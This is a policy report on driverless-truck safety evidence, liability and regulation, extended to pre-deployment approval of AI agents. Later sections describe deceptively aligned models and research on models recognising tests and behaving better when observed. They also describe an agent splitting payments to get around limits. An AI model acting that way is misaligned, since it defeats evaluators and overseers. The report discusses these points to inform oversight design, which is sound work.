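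The biggest change came in July, when Aurora introduced trucks from a different manufacturer, with a new computer and a lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) with a range of one kilometre. Earlier trucks with earlier sensors therefore drove nearly all of the 440,000 miles. If a regulator gave those miles half weight, Aurora would have started its new fleet with the equivalent of about 220,000 miles. No agency has set a weight, and any particular number would be hard to defend.

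Developers can reasonably answer that much of the software stays the same from one release to the next, and that engineers usually change it to correct faults they have seen. They can also replay recordings of old trips through a new version to check that it does at least as well. But the other vehicles in a replay only follow the recording. If the new software brakes two seconds earlier than the old version did, the car behind doesn't react as it would have on the road.

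Updates also undermine the formula's assumption that crashes are independent and happen at a constant rate, which is roughly true of thousands of separate human drivers. A faulty release would put the same mistake into every truck that received it, perhaps within a day. A fleet could drive 100 million miles safely and then have several similar crashes in a week, without any earlier sign of the problem. The TuSimple fault was of this type, since any truck running the same software could have obeyed an old command after a bad restart.

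Suppose each software release stays in service for four months. A truck covering 225,000 miles a year would drive 75,000 miles on it, and 200 trucks would drive 15 million. If no injury crash occurred, that would be enough to compare the release's injury crash rate with the human rate before the next release replaced it. The same comparison for fatal crashes would take about 2,500 trucks. For several years, regulators who want evidence about the version now on the road will have to rely on injuries and lesser collisions, and assume that software which avoids those also avoids deaths. That assumption is plausible, but fatal crashes have their own patterns, such as a car running under the side of a trailer at night.

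### The comparisons companies have published

No truck developer appears to have published a comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers. Developers have published other safety evidence instead. Aurora, for example, simulated about 30 fatal tractor-trailer crashes that happened on Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022, with its own software driving the truck, and concluded that the software would have avoided them.

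The method uses real fatal crashes on the road where Aurora operates, and it gives a better idea than mileage of how the software handles rare emergencies. Aurora chose the crashes, built the simulations and sells the product, so an independent group ought to repeat the work. Even then, the sample would have a deeper limitation, because it contains only crashes that human drivers had. It can show how many of their mistakes the software would avoid, but not the mistakes that only software makes, such as the left turn a truck made into a barrier because of an instruction from two and a half minutes earlier.

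In 2025 Kodiak had its software rated by Nauto, an outside company that sells cameras for monitoring drivers. Nauto scored it 98 out of 100, level with the best human fleet it had rated. Part of the score is for paying attention, on which software can hardly lose points. The rest covers habits such as speeding and harsh driving, which are linked to crashes among human drivers. Whether these habits predict crashes as well for software is unknown, and a truck that keeps to the speed limit can still misread a construction zone.

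The robotaxi industry has better evidence. In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles, nearly 130 times Aurora's total. They compared Waymo's crashes with police records from the same cities and found 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury. The study was Waymo's own, but it used NHTSA's crash reports and public police data, so others can check the result. Even that mileage was too small to settle whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes.

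The result does not apply to trucks, because of their weight and speed, but researchers could use the same method. They would need each truck fleet's miles broken down by month, road type, software version and who was in the cab. NHTSA could collect all of this by adding a few lines to its monthly report. Aurora and Kodiak must already have the figures, since California requires developers to report their test miles as a condition of the permit.

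## Who answers for a driverless truck

After a crash, somebody has to pay the injured, take the penalty and fix the fault. When a person is driving, police can charge the driver, the state can take away the driver's licence, and the carrier normally pays the damages. After an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

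A driverless truck has no driver to answer for it, so responsibility falls on companies. Which company is responsible depends on who owns the truck, whose federal number it runs under and who wrote the software.

### Five parties and four authorities

Besides the carrier, a driverless truck involves a developer that builds the driving system and a truck maker that builds the vehicle. The owner may be the carrier, the developer or a leasing company. The remote assistant may work for the carrier, the developer or a contractor. One company can fill several of these roles.

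| Party | FMCSA | NHTSA | A state | A civil court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Audit, fine, order off the road | Demand crash reports | Cite it, or suspend a Texas authorisation it holds | Award damages for poor upkeep or operation |
| Developer | Very little, unless it is also the carrier | Investigate, order a recall, fine | In California, send notices and restrict or suspend its permit | Award damages for a defective product or negligence |
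| Truck maker | Very little | Investigate, order a recall, fine | Very little | Award damages for a defective truck |
| Owner that only leases out the truck | Very little | Very little | In Texas, cite it if nobody holds an authorisation for the truck | Usually nothing for ownership alone |
| Remote assistant | Act through the carrier, if at all | Nothing | In California, set qualifications and training | Award damages, which the employer normally pays |

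FMCSA can fine a carrier roughly $19,000 for a single safety violation and shut it down immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. NHTSA regulates the product, and its authority extends to the developer because it treats the driving system as vehicle equipment, as Lockridge explains. Its fines for a related series of violations can reach about $139 million, but it does not audit carriers or check how they maintain their trucks.

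The robotaxi company Cruise faced most of these authorities after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023. California suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks later. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, paid NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports and settled with the injured woman. Cruise had built the software, run the cars and held the permits, so it was clear which company to pursue.

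### Developers as carriers, and driving as a service

Aurora still hauls customers' loads as a carrier, a business it calls transportation as a service. FMCSA can therefore examine its maintenance records and question the people who oversee its software.

Developers plan to move to a different arrangement, in which an ordinary carrier owns the trucks and pays for the driving. Kodiak AI's annual report for 2025 describes its version. Since December 2024, Atlas Energy Solutions has owned and operated driverless trucks in the Permian Basin. Kodiak charges a fee per truck or per mile that covers the driving hardware and software, updates, upkeep of the system, and remote monitoring and assistance. It expects contracts to last three to four years. On the highway, Kodiak still hauls freight in its own trucks, but it plans to move those customers to this licence model once driverless long-haul service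 begins.

Aurora is moving in the same direction. Urmson told analysts in May that, under the two companies' preliminary agreement, Hirschbach intends to "own and operate" its 500 trucks, according to MarketBeat (2026).

The developer gains because it no longer has to buy trucks. It also stops being the motor carrier, which puts it largely outside FMCSA's reach. The trucks would carry Hirschbach's USDOT number, and crashes and violations would go on Hirschbach's record. Aurora would still write the software, decide which faults stop a truck and probably run the remote support. FMCSA could ask Hirschbach about all of this, but the people who know the answers would work for Aurora.

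Carriers would also find it hard to check the automated system themselves. FMCSA wrote in 2023 that a carrier with driverless trucks would need a way to ensure that the system is properly maintained and working. A carrier can measure a brake lining, but it will mostly have to trust the developer's word on whether a lidar is correctly calibrated or a software release is sound.

Patterns also become harder to see. An auditor would probably notice if one developer's software made 12 unsafe lane changes in a single fleet, but if 12 carriers each had one, FMCSA's scoring method would not rank them. NHTSA is better placed to spot the pattern because its crash reports identify the automated system, but an unsafe lane change that ends without a crash doesn't produce a report.

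FMCSA has some indirect tools for regulating developers. Its rules forbid anyone to aid or encourage a carrier's violation, and they apply maintenance duties to a carrier's agents as well as its employees. These rules might cover a developer that knowingly cleared a truck with a failed sensor. FMCSA could also argue that the 1984 Act's clause on safe operation already lets it write rules for developers. Until it writes such rules, its legal position against a company that only supplies the driving is weak.

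Congress has closed a similar gap before. Shipping lines and leasing companies supplied the chassis, the wheeled frames that carry containers out of ports, but the truckers who pulled them were cited for bad brakes and lights. In 2005 Congress extended FMCSA's authority to the suppliers. The agency's 2008 rules require them to register, maintain their chassis systematically and act on drivers' reports of defects. Congress could treat developers the same way and let FMCSA's auditors into the rooms where remote staff work. The BUILD America 250 Act would give the manufacturer duties related to real-time driving, but those would be easier to enforce if FMCSA also had a right to inspect.

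### Remote drivers and remote assistants

FMCSA applies the driver rules to a remote driver because that person can operate the truck. A remote driver who watches all day without touching the controls still needs a commercial licence and a medical certificate, and must follow the rules on working hours, drug testing and distraction.

In FMCSA's 2023 account, a remote assistant only advises or authorises, and steps in after the truck has stopped because of a fault or left its operating conditions and stopped. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), describes assistance more loosely, as advice in a situation where it "could provide clarity", which could include help given while the truck is still moving.

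No federal driver rule clearly covers assistants. In 2023 FMCSA asked the public:

- how far the rules on hours, drug testing and physical fitness should apply to them
- whether it should set minimum standards for their training or audit their work
- whether they should have relevant experience, for example as licensed truck drivers
- whether to limit their hours or the number of trucks each one handles

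It has not published its answers. In July 2026, NHTSA opened its own docket on remote assistance, emergency crews and what happens after a crash, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The highway bill's requirement that remote staff hold a commercial licence would settle the question about experience, but apparently not the ones about fatigue and workload.

The people who remotely support Kodiak's trucks are hard to classify as drivers or assistants. When a truck uses what Kodiak calls Assisted Autonomy, a person with a commercial licence sits at a remote station with a steering wheel and pedals and provides "guidance" to the software. Kodiak operates the stations with another company, Vay. If turning the wheel turns the truck, the person can operate the vehicle and is a remote driver under FMCSA's test, whatever Kodiak calls the job. If the software can reject the steering input, the person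 looks more like an assistant. An auditor would have to understand the software to know whether the 11-hour driving limit applies.

How many trucks one assistant may handle matters most when many trucks need help at once. Suppose 200 trucks each drive 600 miles a day and need five minutes of help every 1,000 miles. They would make 120 requests a day, or ten hours of work, which a handful of people could cover. But if a sudden road closure stopped 40 of the trucks within a few minutes while two assistants were on duty, the last truck would wait more than an hour and a half.

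Something similar happened to Waymo in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. According to the company, its robotaxis sent so many requests for confirmation that some responses came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A limit based on average workload would not have prevented these delays.

FMCSA has hired the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to measure the workload, fatigue, alertness and distraction of drivers who work with automated trucks, both in the cab and remotely, using interviews and a simulator. The study will help FMCSA decide on requests to relax the hours rules. Its description does not mention assistants, whose hours have no federal limit.

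### Who gets the ticket

California's rules place the duties on the manufacturer, normally the company that develops the driving system and holds the permit. Kodiak itself received the permit in August, according to AutoTechInsight's *Kodiak AI receives California DMV permit to test heavy-duty autonomous vehicles*. If a carrier later bought Kodiak's driving as a service, the state could still act directly against Kodiak.

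According to Covington, officers who see an automated vehicle break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer since 1 July 2026. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. Neither Covington nor the DMV mentions a fine, but the DMV can compare the notice with others and restrict the company's permit.

The company must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, over a two-way voice link in the vehicle. This is effectively a staffing rule, since a company with two assistants and 40 stranded trucks could not meet it. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave and stay out, and the California DMV may restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit if vehicles break the order.

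A robotaxi can turn at the next corner, but a truck on an interstate at 65 miles an hour covers more than two miles in those two minutes. The next exit may lead to a road its software cannot handle or its permit does not allow. The company might have to stop the truck inside the closed area and tell the fire service where it is. Developers would do well to plan for this with local officials on each route before they remove the driver.

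Texas traffic law treats an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator while the system is engaged, according to the Texas Senate Research Center. Software can't pay a fine, so the citation goes to the holder of the state authorisation or, if there is none, to the vehicle's owner. After a collision, a person may carry out the legal duties on the vehicle's behalf.

Before the 2025 law, Texas treated the owner of the driving system as the operator. For a truck that runs on licensed software, that could well have meant the developer. Now the operator depends on who applied for the authorisation, and a carrier that owns its trucks may apply. The law lets the developer or truck maker sign the statement about the vehicle's abilities while the carrier holds the authorisation. If the software then made a bad lane change, the carrier would get the ticket.

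TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), a handout for police, adds some confusion by describing the operator as the person or entity that causes the driving system to engage. For a truck running a licensed driving system, that might be the carrier's dispatcher or the developer's command centre. A court would follow the statute. An officer at the roadside can start more simply, with the state's online list of authorised vehicles and operators and the contact in the developer's emergency plan. Kodiak AI's *First Responder Interaction Plan* lists a toll-free line to its command centre and a QR sticker on the truck.

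Federal law may yet narrow the states' role. In a letter on 22 July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws, according to Holland & Knight. The wording of the law would determine whether trucks in the programme still had to obey California's emergency orders.

### Minimum insurance

A company that hauls ordinary freight for hire across state lines must carry at least $750,000 in liability insurance. The minimum is $1 million for oil and some other hazardous cargoes, and $5 million for the most dangerous. The $750,000 figure dates from the 1980s and would be more than $2 million today if it had risen with prices.

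The federal insurance requirement applies to the carrier, so a developer that only licenses software has no federal duty to carry liability insurance. California, however, requires the developer to prove that it could pay $5 million. Texas requires a driverless truck to carry only the insurance that state or federal law already requires for that type of vehicle.

Some awards far exceed these sums. A Texas jury ordered Werner to pay about $90 million in 2018 after one of its trucks and a pickup collided on an icy interstate, though the Texas Supreme Court overturned the award in 2025. Large carriers therefore buy much more cover than the minimum. Small carriers may not, and they would have the most trouble paying if licensed software caused a serious crash.

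### A worn brake and a late response

Suppose a carrier owns a loaded truck and buys automated driving as a service. The truck is going 65 miles an hour on a Texas interstate when a stalled car comes into view 400 feet ahead. One of the truck's ten brakes is so worn that the truck has lost a tenth of its stopping power, and the software starts braking one second late. With good brakes, the truck could stop from 60 miles an hour in 250 feet, the longest stopping distance federal rules allow for most new tractors.

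| Brakes | Software | Distance to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | On time | 293 feet | Stops 107 feet short of the car |
| One worn | On time | 326 feet | Stops 74 feet short |
| Good | One second late | 388 feet | Stops 12 feet short |
| One worn | One second late | 421 feet | Hits the car at about 16 miles an hour |

These invented figures assume steady braking. Either fault alone would have been harmless, so the carrier can say the truck would have stopped if the software had reacted in time, and the developer can say it would have stopped with sound brakes. Both would be right, but that would not free either of them from liability, because Texas law allows an injury to have more than one legal cause.

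The carrier is easier to hold responsible. It had to keep the brakes in working order, and the inspection record shows which employee passed the truck that morning. FMCSA can fine the carrier, audit it and count the crash in its safety score.

FMCSA has no comparable case against the developer. NHTSA would receive a report if the car's driver went to hospital. It could then investigate whether the software in other trucks also reacts late, and order a recall.

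In court, the injured driver would need the software's logs and an expert who could interpret them. Texas generally requires a person alleging a design defect to show that a safer design was available, and an earlier release that braked sooner would be strong evidence of this. Texas also presumes that a product's design is not to blame if it met a mandatory federal standard covering the risk. The developer cannot use this defence unless NHTSA turns the performance tests planned in the Unified Agenda into a standard, and even then the injured driver could try to rebut the presumption.

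The truck maker becomes part of the case if its equipment caused the missing second. The software may have sent the brake command on time to a braking system that responded slowly. The developer and the truck maker would then each rely on their own logs, unless the truck carried an independent recorder. The maker would also be exposed to liability if the brake linings wore out early on many of its trucks.

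If a leasing company owned the truck, federal law would generally protect the company from liability based on ownership alone. Federal leasing rules also require a for-hire carrier to control the trucks it leases and take responsibility for operating them.

Suppose, finally, that the truck had pulled over an hour earlier with a brake warning and a remote assistant had cleared it to continue. The assistant could not see the brake lining and had to rely on the data. The injured driver could sue the assistant, but the developer, as the employer, would normally pay for the assistant's carelessness. Even a 16-hour shift would not have broken a federal working-hours rule, and the developer might have no record of the shift to hand over.

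How much the injured driver receives depends on how the jury divides the blame. In Texas, a defendant normally pays only its own share of the damages, but one that is more than half responsible may have to pay all of them. Suppose the damages are $3 million, and the carrier has $750,000 of insurance and nothing else. If the jury puts 60 per cent of the blame on the carrier and 40 per cent on the developer, the driver collects $1.2 million from the developer and $750,000 from the insurer, and loses the remaining $1.05 million. If the shares are reversed, the developer may have to pay the full $3 million. The driver therefore has a strong reason to prove the software fault, even though it is much harder to prove than the worn brake.

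The carrier and the developer can agree in their contract who pays for such losses, and Kodiak expects to offer insurance through partner companies. The contract cannot take away the injured person's right to sue either company, and it cannot transfer the carrier's federal duties to the developer.

### Britain's two licence holders

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured person and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. In the example, the car's driver would not have to prove that the software was late. The insurer, which has the money and the experts, would take that up with the developer. British motor insurance also has no upper limit for personal injury, so the driver would not lose a third of the damages because the carrier could not pay.

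The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes two kinds of company answerable to the regulator. An authorised self-driving entity, typically the developer or the vehicle's manufacturer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. It must be of good repute, have enough money, and keep the vehicle up to the standard on which the government authorised it. A journey with nobody aboard who could take over also needs a licensed operator, which must detect and respond to problems during the trip. The regulator can fine either company, or suspend its authorisation or licence. These companies also commit a crime if they withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false safety information, and senior managers can be personally liable.

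One company may hold both roles, as Aurora presumably would under its current model. If a haulier bought the trucks and the driving, the developer would remain the authorised entity and the regulator could still question it directly about the missing second, so the American gap between carrier and developer would not arise.

The operator and the developer could still dispute where their responsibilities divide. If a dirty camera slows the software's reaction, the operator may blame the design, and the developer may blame poor cleaning. The Act leaves much of the detail of this division to regulations.

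Britain has not yet tried the scheme on freight. The government announced in June 2025 that it would bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. It brought forward pilots of driverless taxi- and bus-like services to spring 2026, under a separate passenger-transport permit that does not cover lorries. It also asked for evidence, over the winter of 2025–26, on how authorisation and operator licensing should work.

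## Approving AI agents before they act

Under Britain's scheme, a company will need government authorisation before its vehicles may drive themselves. No American statute requires anything similar for AI agents, so an agent could start booking freight or paying invoices without government review. Developers decide when their agents are ready, mostly under their own safety policies, and sometimes let outsiders test the agents first. Researchers and legislators have proposed adapting most of the methods that regulators use for driverless trucks to AI agents, but some suit agents much better than others.

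### What the law requires before release

An agent consists of a general-purpose AI model, a set of instructions, and tools such as a web browser, an email account or access to a payment system. One company may train the model, another may build the agent, and a third may deploy it. The main state laws cover only companies that train frontier models. These are among the most capable models, and the laws identify them by the computing power used to train them.

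California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to publish two kinds of document, but the state doesn't approve either. Large developers must publish a yearly framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from using a model inside the company, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report on a new model before or when releasing it, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

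New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks. Illinois goes further by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The compliance audit would show the public whether a company had met its obligations, but a company could pass it and still release a dangerous model.

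These laws also concern disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An agent that paid a thousand wrong invoices would cause far less harm than that. The company that built it on another company's model would usually have no duties under the law.

The European Union comes closer to prior approval. Its AI Act will require companies to show that high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, meet its requirements before selling them. Companies will assess most of these systems themselves, much as American truck makers certify their own brakes. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Software that books freight would probably not count as high-risk.

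The US government has relied on voluntary arrangements. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An executive order in June expressly did not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for AI models, according to the government-relations firm ML Strategies. In August the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing models, but it had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not know what a model had to do to pass.

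### Bills that would put a gate before release

Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in early December in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | What release would require |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Approval |
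| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard, though the government could block a model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company | Compliance with government safety standards, including before use inside the company |

Of the three bills, the MONITOR Act is the most like California's truck permit. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, big developers already seek the government's agreement before major releases, whatever the official documents say. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Unless Congress passes them within weeks, all three bills will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress in January, like the trucking bills.

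Supporters of prior approval for AI agents argue much as supporters of truck permits do. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders in September, citing incidents of models escaping human oversight. They asked for binding standards, mandatory independent audits, and examinations before companies deploy models internally or to the public. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) compared voluntary oversight of AI with Congress's failure to regulate social media.

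Opponents mostly object that government is too slow and lacks the capacity. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report by John Bailey, argues for starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that requiring approval before release can constrain developers only as far as the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has the staff and tools to keep up. But it also notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government might do the assessments itself, faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

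That makes approval of models look feasible. Approving agents is a much larger job, because thousands of companies can build different agents on the same five developers' models. An approver would have to decide which agents to examine and what to ask about them, and the methods used to oversee driverless trucks might help with both.

### Operating conditions for software that can do almost anything

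Operating conditions for an agent would mostly describe its own actions, rather than its surroundings as a truck's do. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "operational envelope" of this kind for agents that work inside companies. The envelope lists the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the conditions that must hold at every step, and the regulations that apply. A run complies only if every step satisfies all four. One payment to an unlisted account would put the whole run outside the envelope, even if the agent did everything else correctly.

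Some limits on AI agents don't depend on the model, which is an advantage over driverless trucks. A truck has to detect fog before it can follow a rule against driving in it, but a payment system can refuse every transfer above $5,000 without the agent having to detect anything. An examiner can test a limit of that kind like any other software.

Approving agents in advance is hard because people buy them to handle tasks that nobody listed beforehand. An agent with a browser and an email account can do much of what an office worker does, and no examiner could try all of it. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) counts this discretion among the main problems that agents create for the people they act for. Harmless steps can also add up to something harmful. An agent that may not pay more than $5,000 at once could pay a false invoice for $20,000 in four parts. An envelope can forbid this only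 if somebody thinks of it in advance.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that, under agency law, a court can decide whether a human agent's act fell within its authority even if the principal, the person the agent acts for, never mentioned that act. The principal must also remain able to assess the agent's work, give it instructions and end the relationship. These requirements are sensible for software too. But the court decides after the money has been spent, and a seller who reasonably believed that the agent had authority can often hold the principal to the deal.

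The best way to handle open-ended tasks is to approve an agent for a narrow task and give it only the tools for that task. Developers can object that this gives up the generality that makes agents useful, and that approving every task separately would be endless work. An approver could limit the work by examining only agents that can move money, sign contracts or operate equipment. A shipper that wants freight booked loses little if the same agent can't trade shares.

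### Levels of autonomy and certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for agents, a counterpart to SAE's levels for vehicles, based on the role left to the user. It treats autonomy as a choice the developer makes, separate from what the agent can do. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The examples in the last column apply the levels to a shipper's clerk who asks an agent to arrange ten truckloads.

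| Level | User's role | What happens to the ten loads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk finds and books the trucks, and the agent suggests prices when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the loads, and the clerk can take over any of the agent's share |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and books, asking the clerk about preferences along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything, but needs the clerk for a password, an obstacle it can't get past or a consequential payment |
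| 5 | Observer | The agent books and pays, and the clerk can only read the log or shut it off |

A driverless truck that stops until a remote assistant authorises it to move is behaving like a Level 4 agent on Feng and colleagues' scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale, which is based on the user's role, with scales based on how well an agent performs tasks or on the role the agent takes. The user's role seems the most practical basis for approving agents, because a developer can change it by design and an examiner can observe it.

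Feng and colleagues propose using the levels in autonomy certificates. The developer gives an outside body a private copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, modelled on a safety case, to show that the agent will act at a stated level and no higher. The outside body could be a government institute, a non-profit evaluator or a company. It runs its own tests and, if the results support the case, issues a digital certificate that other developers and agents can read. The certificate covers one combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings. If the developer changes any of these, it has to apply again, though small changes may get a quicker review.

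A Level 4 certificate would mean that an agent always stops for approval, even when it could finish alone, but the proposed test measures only how much help the agent needs. In this *assisted evaluation*, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it fails, a standby user gives it more and more help until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines its level. To check that the agent always stops for approval, an examiner has to count the times it should have asked and didn't. If it asked in all 300 trials, its failure rate would be below about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. An agent that should ask for approval 1,000 times a week might still fail to ask up to ten times a week. A developer would do better to build the approval into the payment system, so that no money moves without it.

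The approver is a weak point too. Feng and colleagues ask how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping", and the behavior of the drivers who watched a reliable car steer into an obstacle suggests that this will be hard. Feng and colleagues' definition also lets the user be another AI agent, so a regulator that relied on Level 4 would have to require that the approver be a person. Kolt doubts whether conventional monitoring can govern agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, and a clerk who gets an approval request every few seconds can't judge them properly.

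An agent's autonomy level doesn't measure its danger, either. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs one click of approval to earn money may pose a similar risk to one that needs none. Likewise, a carrier can't tell from a truck's SAE level whether the truck merges safely. The certificates would help sort agents, for example by which ones need closer examination, but they could not replace that examination.

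### Staged permits and software that changes weekly

No law sets out stages for AI agents as California does for driverless trucks, but the method would be easy to copy. An agent could start by drafting actions for a person to carry out, then act with a person approving each step, and finally act alone within its limits. Under a related rule in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance*, the more autonomy an agent has, the more test scenarios it must face and the higher the share it must pass, with engineers setting the numbers.

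Staged approval should go faster for agents than for trucks. A truck needs months to cover 500,000 miles, while an agent can process last year's invoices overnight. An agent's mistakes are also more frequent than fatal crashes, so a short trial reveals more, and they are often less harmful. Replays have the same weakness for agents as for trucks, because the carriers in last year's emails can't react to what the new agent writes, which is a good reason to include a stage with live work.

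Updates are the harder problem. California's truck permits apparently stay valid when the software changes. Feng and colleagues' certificate would lapse whenever the model or its instructions changed. This is more rigorous, but the certificate could need renewing every few weeks. An agent's builder may not control when the model changes, since it usually rents the model online from the company that trained it. Model companies commonly offer dated versions that stay the same for a while, so a certificate could apply to one of those versions. When the company retires that version, the builder would have to rerun the tests on its successor before switching.

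A truck developer also has to build each new truck, but a company can start a thousand copies of an agent in minutes. A trial with one copy is weak evidence of what happens when a thousand bid for the same trucks. California can restrict the size of a fleet, and a permit for an agent could likewise limit its daily transactions and raise the limit in steps.

### Safety cases for AI

Some AI developers have started writing safety cases for their models, like those California requires for driverless trucks. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind use them for only some risks, while other proposals would have a developer argue that the probability of its model causing a catastrophe stays below a set threshold throughout a deployment.

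In a 2024 proposal, Clymer and colleagues distinguished several kinds of safety argument. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a given harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it can be trusted not to try. For an agent that pays invoices, inability is the easiest to show. If the payment system accepts only accounts on a list, the agent can't pay a stranger, and an examiner can confirm this by attempting such a payment.

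Arguments about trust are much harder to support. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies methods from older safety-critical industries to AI, uses *deceptive alignment* as part of its case study. A deceptively aligned model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. Such a model might behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a truck's front tyre behaves the same on a test track whether or not engineers are filming it.

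*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes safety case methods as nascent and leaves open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast. A case written for one model may not hold for its successor. This problem is less serious when the case is about the controls around an agent, because a list of permitted accounts works the same way whichever model runs the agent.

### Models that recognise a test

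In 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel truck engines settled with the US government over software that kept emissions within the limits during the federal test and let them rise on the highway. Engineers wrote that software, but a language model can learn to tell tests from real work without anybody intending it.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one test and one real example, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work. Models have improved since. Spotting a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it can. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that appeared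 to represent being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some cases.

As a result, certification loses some of its value, mainly as a check on how an agent will behave rather than on what it can do. A model can behave better during a test than in use, but it can't pass a test of a skill it lacks unless its developer trained it on the test questions. Tests can therefore still show that an agent reads invoices accurately, but they are a poor guide to whether it would refuse a bribe or leave alone a file it shouldn't open.

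Examiners can make tests more realistic, though each improvement may work only until the next model arrives. A supervised stage on real work has a more lasting advantage, because the agent sees few signs of a test. It might still notice that a person approves each payment. A deployer could hide this check by having the bank hold every payment for an hour while a clerk reviews it, without telling the agent. Limits outside the model avoid the problem, since a blocked transfer fails whether or not the agent believes it is in a test.

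### Equal safety without a baseline

FMCSA had to apply its equal-safety test to beacons without knowing how many crashes triangles prevent, and many AI agents lack a similar baseline. Few companies count how often their staff send a confidential file to the wrong person or agree to bad terms. No ordinary worker's record could serve as a comparison for the catastrophes that worry legislators, such as a model helping somebody make a pathogen.

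The July version of the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsor has since revised, instead required a developer to reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh it. This avoids the problem of the missing baseline, but it permits more risk wherever a developer expects large benefits, and the people exposed to the risk may receive few of them. FMCSA would not let a carrier have more crashes because its freight was valuable. Americans for Responsible Innovation also complained that the July bill left the decision to release dangerous models with the developers, who would naturally be optimistic about the benefits.

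For a narrow office task, a deployer can often create the missing baseline itself. Accounts departments already find and correct wrong payments, so a company could count its clerks' mistakes for a few months before handing the work to an agent. An approver could require that count as a condition of the permit, which FMCSA never did for warning triangles.

### An agent that books freight and pays carriers

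A hypothetical shipper wants an agent to hire trucks for its loads, confirm delivery and pay the carriers. The agent's operating conditions might be as follows.

| Subject | Condition | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Freight | Dry goods in sealed trailers between the shipper's own sites, with no hazardous or oversize loads | Booking system |
| Carriers | On the shipper's approved list, with active FMCSA registration and insurance that day | Booking system |
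| Price | At most 15 per cent above the route's recent average, and never over $5,000 a load | Booking system |
| Volume | At most 40 loads a day | Booking system |
| Payment | Once per load, after confirmed delivery, to the account on file | Payment system |
| New bank details | A clerk phones the carrier on a number already on file | Payment system, which takes no new accounts from the agent |
| Messages | Only to approved carriers about current loads, with no promises of future business | Mail filter for the address, the model for the wording |
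| Trouble | Stop booking and alert the clerk on duty if documents conflict or a carrier cancels | The model |

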